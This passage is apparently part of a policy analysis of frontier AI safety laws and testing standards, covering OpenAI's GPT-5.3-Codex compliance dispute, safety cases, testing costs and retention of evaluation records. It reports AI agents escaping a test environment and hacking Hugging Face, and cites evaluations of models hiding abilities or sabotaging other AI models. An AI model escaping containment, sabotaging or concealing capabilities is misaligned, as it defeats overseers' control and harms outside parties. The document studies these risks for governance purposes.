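Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would let a company write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of the framework. Supporters of the approach can reply that developers understand their own models better than legislators do, and that a company can update its promises as the technology changes, while a statute can't keep up. The developer also knows in advance what the law requires of it, which isn't possible under negligence law.

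That last advantage depends on the promises being clear. Clarity became an issue five weeks after SB 53 took effect, in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision.

#### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, classified the model as "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model deserved it, but it had passed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability and applied the safeguards against misuse by hackers.

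The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out other safeguards that its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a High cybersecurity rating. If that was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

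OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify this in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

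Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its evidence about autonomy was weak. The company acknowledged that it had no robust evaluation for long-range autonomy. It relied instead on the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group and on substitutes such as a test of how well models carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Other results in the system card were evidence of greater autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI, the US government's testing body, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. These results don't prove that the model had the degree of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, because the company had not defined a firm threshold.

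OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its decision. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but withheld safeguards for autonomy because it had not found evidence of one. If it had applied the cautious rule to both, the model would probably have needed the disputed safeguards even under OpenAI's reading of the framework. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own rule for handling missing evidence. If a developer's framework doesn't specify one, the developer can wait until release to choose, when it has the most reason to pick the most convenient rule.

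If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that its existing measures were enough. The company monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use, although it had seen signs that the model rarely tried to misbehave.

A judge would therefore have to decide who benefits from unclear wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project's reading, but they often interpret an ambiguous penal law in favor of the defendant, which would help OpenAI. A safety framework resembles both because the company writes it and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. If courts favor the developer, companies will have even more reason to write vaguely.

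#### What officials did

California's attorney general has not announced any enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint remains an allegation, and no court has ruled on either reading.

A second complaint from the Midas Project relied less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said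 it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project points out that this older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

California did sue OpenAI in November, over a different event. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, considers a mistake (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue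 AI hacks*, 2026).

The lawsuit relies on California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, lacked proper oversight, and broke its own internal policies. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This argument resembles a negligence claim, though its legal basis is different. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

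The case also shows that a safety test can itself injure outsiders, a risk that all six standards can easily miss. Thorough testing often means removing a model's safeguards and giving it tools. Tamarack's novice trial uses harmless materials to avoid such injuries. A developer testing a model's hacking skills has to contain the model as well as measure those skills, and a standard that counts only the number or difficulty of tests would reward the developer for taking more risk.

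### Fixed test counts and pass rates

China's standard for generative AI services avoids arguments about words such as "reasonable" by setting numbers. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the requirements in February 2024, and a national standard with the same approach took effect in November 2025. A provider must prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and infringement of privacy. It must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The 2024 document then sets these pass marks:

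| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Answers to questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Human review of training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

An advantage of these rules is that Tamarack would know before launch whether it had passed, and an inspector could repeat the calculation. The rules also limit unnecessary refusals, a problem for users that other standards rarely measure, so a developer could not pass with a model that refuses everything.

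If a regulator applied the refusal test to toxins, Tamarack's model could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. At that 5% rate, someone who tries 20 differently worded requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent. A 95% refusal rate may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions that could kill thousands of people. The test would also reveal little about how the model handles disguised requests like the one Tamarack's testers found, unless the question bank included similar ones.

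Chance also affects the result. A model that really refuses 93% of forbidden questions has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring 95% or better on a random sample of 300. A larger sample would reduce this problem, but regulators would still have to decide what the pass mark should be. That depends on how bad a wrong answer is and what an attacker could do with it, so setting a numerical standard requires the same judgments it was meant to avoid.

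### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Nuclear operators and railways also use them. The operator starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. Reviewers can then look for the weakest part of the argument.

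OpenAI has adopted safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had added safety cases to the company's process and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

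Tamarack's safety case would start with the claim that releasing the model does not materially increase the chance that a novice makes a toxin. Tamarack could support this by showing that the model helps novices no more than a search engine does. The exam result gives reason to doubt that, and Tamarack skipped the trial that could have tested it. Tamarack could instead argue that the safeguards block dangerous help, but that argument depends on a patch nobody has checked. Tamarack therefore has no complete argument for release, even though no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

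A safety case mainly changes what happens when evidence is missing. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that Tamarack was careless, whereas a safety case requires Tamarack to support its claim before release, so a gap in the evidence counts against the company. In OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the lack of a good autonomy test would have been a gap in the company's case for release, and OpenAI could not have used it to justify leaving out the safeguards.

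A developer can also see from its safety case when an old argument no longer holds. Many developers have argued that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on tasks that told it to sabotage another AI model, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken this argument. If it no longer holds, the developer must show that its safeguards would stop the model from doing serious damage, or that the model would not try to.

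Safety cases have failed in other industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the fire hazard. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company with a launch date has a similar incentive to look for evidence that its model is safe. How strict a safety case is depends on who reviews it, and OpenAI designed its own process.

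The EU comes closest to requiring safety cases by law. Developers that sign its code of practice must file model reports that justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. But release doesn't require the AI Office's approval, so a gap in the justification won't necessarily delay it.

### What testing costs and whether it delays releases

All of these standards involve some judgment about burden, and the Hand formula includes it explicitly. There is little public data on what testing costs. OpenAI's system card reports that red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking part of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in two campaigns. At an assumed $200 an hour, that labor would cost about $700,000. The total cost of testing would be higher at that rate, because this estimate leaves out computing power, the company's own evaluations and the work of fixing what the testers found.

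Such amounts are small for the largest developers. The state laws count a company as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, and Tamarack's $2 million trial would cost a company just above that threshold 0.4% of its yearly revenue. A laboratory with little revenue would find the same bill harder to pay, even if its model were equally dangerous.

Delay may cost more than the tests. Suppose the trial takes six weeks and Tamarack expects to earn $5 million a week from the new model, so the trial postpones $30 million in revenue. If competitors permanently took a third of that, the trial would cost $12 million in total. To be worthwhile, it would then have to lower the probability of a $1 billion disaster by about 1 in 83, compared with 1 in 500 when the cost of delay is left out. Users would also wait longer for the model's benefits. Tamarack could shorten the delay by starting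 the trial on an earlier checkpoint, though the results would then describe a slightly different model.

The best available evidence on delay comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared when each became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

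Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other factors, such as limited computing power or language support. The regulatory problems came mostly from data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act or other regulations had caused a delay.

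Users in the UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest on a general capabilities index. Users in the EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026.

Given these numbers, it is hard to argue that Europe's testing rules had already kept many models out, but the rules could still do so later. The AI Act's duties applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet impose fines for breaking them. The study also measures delay as the gap between markets, so it would record no delay if a developer postponed its launch in all three to finish its tests.

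Developers sometimes support stricter requirements. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the company might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain from rules that held back its competitors. A testing requirement with a high fixed cost would hold back new competitors, because they have far fewer customers to spread the cost over than a company with billions in revenue.

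## Which testing records must be kept, and for how long?

As of December 2026, no US state requires a frontier developer to keep its full test records. California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep whatever they redact from their published safety documents, and Illinois will also require large developers to keep their audit reports. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for ten years, but the Code doesn't clearly require them to keep the raw outputs. New York enacted a much stronger rule in December 2025 and repealed it three months later.

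| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Information redacted from published documents | Five years, with no stated start |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An unredacted copy of each audit report | As long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | A detailed description of the evaluations, safeguards and model architecture | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
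| EU Code, same chapter | Information about serious incidents | At least five years from the incident or its documentation, whichever is later |
| EU Code, Transparency chapter | General documentation of the model | At least ten years after release |
| New York, as signed in December 2025 (repealed) | The safety protocol, and test information detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years |

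### Five years for redacted information

All three state laws let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that does so must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. It must also "retain the unredacted information for five years", in the words of the amended New York act published by the New York State Senate.

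Suppose Tamarack publishes a transparency report and blacks out two sentences about the exam questions its model answered best. Under this clause, Tamarack must keep those two sentences but may delete the exam, the model's answers and the scoring sheets the next day. It could also avoid the duty by leaving the sentences out of the report. The states require only summaries of risk assessments, and a developer that writes a short summary has less to redact and so less to keep.

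A developer that breaks the retention rule may not be fined. The penalty sections in New York and Illinois list the violations that can lead to a fine, such as failing to publish a required document or breaking the company's own framework, but neither lists failing to retain information. Tamarack could still be fined if it promised in its framework to keep the records. In Illinois, the yearly auditor must check compliance with the section that contains the retention rule and describe any material deviation, so the audit could at least reveal a missing file.

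The audit report must be kept for longer. The act published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and the company's internal controls, but it need not reproduce any test data. The developer may also forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials, or to take notes. If Tamarack then deletes its transcripts, the auditor may have no copy, and the report will show only that the auditor reviewed them.

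### The replication duty that New York dropped

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, required large developers to record the specific tests and results used in their required assessments, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Developers had to keep these records, along with an unredacted copy of their safety protocol that included the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

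The wording came almost unchanged from SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, and went further than the current clause. Developers had to create a record as well as keep it, although only "as and when reasonably possible". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, other than for training or evaluation, so the duty began before staff started using a new model and continued if they kept using it after customers lost access. The attorney general could also seek the act's original, much higher fines for failing to keep the records.

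The clause covered only tests "used in any assessment", so a developer might have argued that it could discard unwelcome results it had never used. The clause also gave outsiders no right to repeat the tests. The attorney general could demand the safety protocol under the act, but officials would have needed another power to obtain the test information.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article that contained these duties. The new article's only retention duty is the five-year rule for redacted information. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. On a literal reading, the replication duty was therefore in force for eight days before the amendment moved the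 act's start date to 1 January 2027.

#### The reasons given

Hochul gave no public reason for removing this duty. In her approval memo, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she complained generally that the bill lacked specificity. That criticism fits the replication clause poorly, since the clause specified what to keep, for how long and in how much detail. Developers could reasonably have asked what "sufficient detail" meant, but the state could have defined it. The amendment's findings, which call for a "robust and transparent evidence environment", don't explain the removal either.

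The duty probably disappeared because California's law, SB 53, had no equivalent. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had proposed replacing the bill's entire text with the wording of SB 53. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators then pass a second bill changing it. This process produced a compromise after Hochul reportedly threatened a veto, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

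Legislators won back some of their provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the ban on releasing unsafe models and the computing-cost threshold as major losses but doesn't mention test records.

Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Opponents of the original bill, including a political group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, had warned of a patchwork of state rules. Uniform rules save companies work when two states would otherwise require the same information in different forms or by different deadlines. Uniformity is a weaker reason to drop a retention duty, because a developer could have kept its full test records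 for New York without breaking any California rule.

New York's new AI office might be able to restore part of the duty through its rulemaking power. But the act doesn't mention new record-keeping requirements, so a developer could argue that the office had exceeded its powers.

### Ten years in the EU

The EU Code has two ten-year record-keeping rules. Under the one in the Transparency chapter, signatories must complete a standard form and keep it for at least ten years after the model's initial release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The form covers such things as the model's license, size, training data and energy use, but the institute does not list test results among its categories.

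The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to keep a "detailed description of the model evaluations", including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing certain methods. This second requirement follows the ten-year rule but has no period of its own, so it's unclear how long those records must be kept.

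A developer could probably satisfy the ten-year rule by keeping a description of an evaluation without its raw data. Tamarack, for example, could write 40 pages on how it ran its toxin exam and what the model scored, keep them until 2037, and delete every answer the model gave.

Other parts of the chapter make early deletion riskier. A signatory's model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can later ask for a "sufficiently large number" more. A developer that has deleted its transcripts could only rerun the test, and the model might give different answers. The chapter doesn't set a deadline for these requests or say how long developers must keep the transcripts.

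Five samples also preserve very little of a large test. If 1% of the transcripts contain dangerous help, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including one. Developers must also provide transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which helps if their staff have noticed the dangerous ones.

The chapter's rules for serious incidents come closer to protecting raw evidence. The developer must analyze the root cause, including the inputs used and the outputs that led to the incident, and keep the relevant information it gathers for at least five years. But it can't keep information that no longer exists, and according to the chapter's preamble, information from before an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of it.

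Even if a developer outside the EU refuses to sign the Code, Article 54 of the AI Act normally requires it to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. For models with systemic risk, this documentation includes a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, but again not the raw data.

### One model under three clocks

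Suppose Tamarack releases a model on 1 March 2027, publishes its transparency report the same day, and withdraws the model on 1 September 2034.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock ends | Position relative to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years from publication | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2032 | Two and a half years before |
| Ten years from release | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2037 | Two and a half years after |
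| Deployment plus five years | 1 September 2034 | 1 September 2039 | Five years after |

Under the state rule, Tamarack could destroy the redacted information while people were still using the model. Starting the retention period at withdrawal avoids this problem, but it doesn't always keep records the longest. If Tamarack withdrew the model after two years, a rule requiring records to be kept during deployment and for five years afterward would expire in March 2034, three years before the EU's. The EU's ten-year rule lasts longer for any model in use for less than five years, and developers often replace their models sooner than that.

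#### When the clock starts

The state laws require developers to keep the redacted text "for five years" but don't say when the five years start. Publication is the most natural starting point, because the duty arises when a developer redacts a document it publishes, but a developer could count from another date. If Tamarack wrote the redacted sentences in November 2026 and kept the report on its website until June 2035, it could count from the day it wrote them in order to delete them early, in November 2031, or be cautious and count from the day it took the report down, keeping them until June 2040.

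Illinois's phrase "a frontier model" raises a different problem, because an audit covers a company's compliance over a year and may involve several models. Read literally, the phrase means that the five-year retention period doesn't begin until the developer offers no frontier models at all, so a company that always offers one would have to keep every audit report indefinitely. Legislators may have meant only the models the audit covered, but "those frontier models" would have been clearer.

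In the EU, it is unclear whether updating a model restarts the retention period. Under the Safety and Security chapter, one model can have many versions, and the meaning of "model" depends on the context. If Tamarack substantially retrains its model in March 2034 and tests it again, the company might have to keep the new records until 2044, ten years after the new version went on the market. If the period runs from the original release, Tamarack could discard them in 2037, after only three years.

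A record-keeping period tied to deployment is hard to apply to open models. Tamarack could remove the weights from its own website in 2034, but other people would still have copies and could keep sharing them. Tamarack might argue that it had stopped making the model available. A regulator could answer that people were still using the model and that its dangers remained.

### What old test records are for

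Harm from a model can come to light long after its release. Suppose police discover in 2033 that someone used Tamarack's 2027 model to make a toxin. Investigators would want to know whether the tests had revealed the danger, whether staff had understood the results, and whether the patched safeguard had worked. If Tamarack had followed only the state retention rule, it could have deleted even the redacted parts of its report in 2032.

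Victims may need the same evidence in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A person with such an injury from Tamarack's model could therefore sue until March 2052, fifteen years after the Code would let Tamarack throw away its description of the tests. Old records can also help the developer show that it tested carefully and had no reason to expect the harm.

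In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, even if AI laws would allow its deletion. This duty begins only when the company expects the suit, so it doesn't cover transcripts that the company deleted years earlier under an ordinary 90-day deletion policy.

Researchers also need old records to compare models. Suppose Tamarack's 2027 model scores 40% on a hacking test and its 2031 model scores 70%. The new model may be more capable, or testers may have given it better tools and more attempts. Staff can separate these explanations only if they know how the first test was run. Ideally, they would also rerun the old model with the new tools, which requires keeping its checkpoint.

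Full transcripts also let staff correct scoring mistakes. If Tamarack learns in 2031 that its automated grader had marked dangerous but vaguely worded answers as harmless, it can regrade the 2027 answers. If it had kept only the original score, it couldn't work out how large the error was.

The EU Code gives developers another reason to keep old evidence. A signatory can skip some duties, such as publishing a summary of its model report, if a new model is at least as safe as an earlier reference model, but it must justify this comparison. A developer may therefore still be relying on tests of the earlier model after the ten-year period for keeping a description of those tests has ended.

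### What long retention costs and endangers

Storing test records is cheap. A million transcripts of 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 gigabytes and cost about $24 a year to store, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Fifty saved checkpoints of two terabytes each would cost about $24,000 a year, which is still little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Keeping the records usable costs more, because to repeat a 2027 test in 2039, Tamarack might need old software, discontinued chips and access to online services that no longer exist.

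The greater concern is that the records can contain dangerous material. A thorough test of a dangerous model can produce working instructions for a toxin, attacks on real software and a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards. A saved checkpoint without refusal training is even more dangerous, because a thief could use it to produce new answers. The longer Tamarack keeps this material, the more chances thieves have to steal it. Leaked test questions and answers can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

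Some records contain personal information, such as conversations with real users or the names of people who took part in a laboratory trial. EU data protection law limits how long a company can keep such data, and the Code's rule on incident records does not override those limits. Removing names would often solve the problem, though conversations can identify people in other ways.

Long retention may also make engineers less candid. An engineer who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read her notes in 2038 may write "further work recommended" when she means that the safeguard doesn't work. A company might avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results, as it might under a ban on dangerous models. New York's original act partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to record their tests.

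These dangers justify limiting who can see the records, encrypting them and keeping the most dangerous material offline more than they justify letting developers delete everything. A developer already has to protect a frontier model's weights for as long as it offers the model, and it could protect the test files in much the same way.

### Raw data in drug safety

US drug regulators faced a similar question in the 1970s, after inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large private testing company, had fabricated safety data. A final report could look sound even when nobody had done the work. In 1978, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on good laboratory practice for safety studies without human subjects, such as animal studies.

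The rules require laboratories to keep raw data, defined as worksheets, notes and other records of original observations needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study's report. A laboratory must generally keep them for at least two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the company submits the results, whichever period is shorter. If the company never submits the study, for example because the results were unfavorable, the laboratory must still keep the records for at least two years after the work ends.

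These periods are shorter than the EU's ten years, and sometimes shorter than the states' five. But an FDA inspector who arrives before the period ends can compare a report with the observations behind it. An official who visits Tamarack might find only the two redacted sentences, even in the first week, and a longer state retention period would not preserve any more transcripts.

The FDA also requires the records of a laboratory that closes to go to the archives of the company that commissioned the study, with written notice to the agency. New York and Illinois have no comparable rule for AI developers, so if Tamarack went bankrupt in 2030, neither state's act would determine who had to keep its files.

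Drug regulators disagree on how long records should be kept. For clinical trials, EU law requires the sponsor and investigator to keep the main trial file for at least 25 years. The harm from an AI model can outlast its commercial life, especially if someone has stolen or downloaded the weights. Investigators would then need the records of that model's own tests, even though AI models change faster than drugs and a test from 2027 may be of little use to researchers studying the models of 2052.

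## What must a test record contain for an outsider to repeat the test?

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same AI model, the same software around it, the same questions and the same scoring rules. To judge whether the result supports the developer's decision, the outsider also needs to know what else the developer tried and who drew the conclusion. New York's repealed replication clause required enough detail to repeat a test but didn't specify which details.

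### One test, summarized and recorded in full

Suppose Tamarack writes 150 questions, each describing a laboratory procedure with toxins that went wrong, and asks its next model to find the mistake in each. It publishes a short summary reporting that the model answered 40% of the questions correctly and human experts 54%. Tamarack therefore concludes that the model can't give expert-level help. The table compares this summary with a full record of the same test.

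| Item | Published summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's public name | A checkpoint from 19 days before release |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Refusal training on; the model refused 50 questions |
| System prompt | Not stated | Full text, including an instruction to answer in under 100 words |
| Tools and software | Not stated | No web search; a copy of the testing program |
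| Sampling settings | Not stated | Low randomness |
| Number of tries | Not stated | One per question |
| Compute budget | Not stated | Up to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per question |
| Test items | "An internal test" | All 150 questions and the correct answers |
| Transcripts | None | Every prompt and everything the model wrote |
| Scoring | Percentage correct | Grading by another AI model; refusals count as wrong; specialists agreed with 26 of the 30 grades they checked |
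| Human testers | "Experts" | 12 biologists with no experience of toxins, five minutes per question |
| Elicitation | Not stated | Three prompts tried; no extra training |
| Dropped tests | None mentioned | A run without refusal training, stopped after 80 questions with 50 correct |
| Decisions | "We conclude" | Names and dates; the biosecurity lead objected in writing |

The full record undermines Tamarack's conclusion, because the 40% score partly reflected how often the model refused to answer. The model correctly answered 60 of the 100 questions it attempted, or 60%, which is above the experts' 54%. The refused questions may have been harder than the rest, but the abandoned run without refusal training also produced a score above the experts', at 62.5%.

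### The model and the software around it

The record needs to identify the exact set of weights tested, because an outsider may otherwise test a different model under the same name. Nineteen days of further training could have made Tamarack's model better or worse at these questions, and nobody could tell whether a different score came from the training or from a mistake in the test.

If the record doesn't show which safeguards were on, an outsider can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the knowledge or refuses to share it. In the proposed reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that developers who report only tests with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses those safeguards.

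The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each question, can also change a score. Tamarack's 100-word limit may have cut off details that would have earned marks. An outsider who didn't know about the limit might get a higher score and wrongly suspect the company of hiding something.

The software around a model, often called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. The harness can greatly affect a model's score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

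ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how the two harnesses differ. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The September version of Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. That 37.2-point gain is much larger than the gain from upgrading the model, which was less than eight points on the standard harness.

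OpenAI had found the same effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results in September confirmed that these settings matter.

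The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapted harness is usually more relevant to safety because OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so people who want to misuse the model would have them too. If a developer set its danger threshold at 80% on a test like this, GPT-6.2 Astra would be above or below it depending on the harness.

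Leaving out the harness can also reverse a ranking. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On the standard harness, Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's table also shows OpenAI's models rising from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, but only the July figure comes from the standard harness. On that harness, the September score was 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

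#### Sampling, tries and compute

Sampling settings control how much chance affects the model's choice of words. With little randomness, ten tries at a question produce nearly the same answer, but with more, one may be much better than the others. If the record omits these settings or the number of tries, an outsider can't tell whether a score is a typical result or the best of many.

The number of questions and tries also determines how precise a score is. If Tamarack's 150 questions are a random sample of the questions it could have asked, its 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. In a 2026 document, AI 800-3, NIST used 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks to test generalized linear mixed models, a type of statistical model. It found that they often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. An outsider who wants to apply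 them needs the result for each question, not just the overall percentage.

A compute budget limits how much work the model may do on a task. With the standard harness, the September version of Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted harness, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. An outsider who knew the effort setting but not the harness could therefore predict very little about the score. The total cost can't replace the effort setting in the record either, because on the standard harness the low-effort run cost about $38,000 and the maximum-effort run about $26,000.

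### Questions, transcripts and scoring

Small changes to a test's questions can hide an increase in a dangerous ability. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, tests whether models can solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show a difference between the models. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report.

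When a test is private, outsiders may not even know what kind of ability it measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and steps toward making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. One example question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have made this much clearer.

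Raw transcripts let outsiders find errors that nobody was looking for. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the puzzle games and found that the model did badly because it had to interpret each game from scratch after every move. OpenAI could not have learned this from the score alone. In Tamarack's case, an outsider with the transcripts could count the 50 refusals even if the company had never noticed them.

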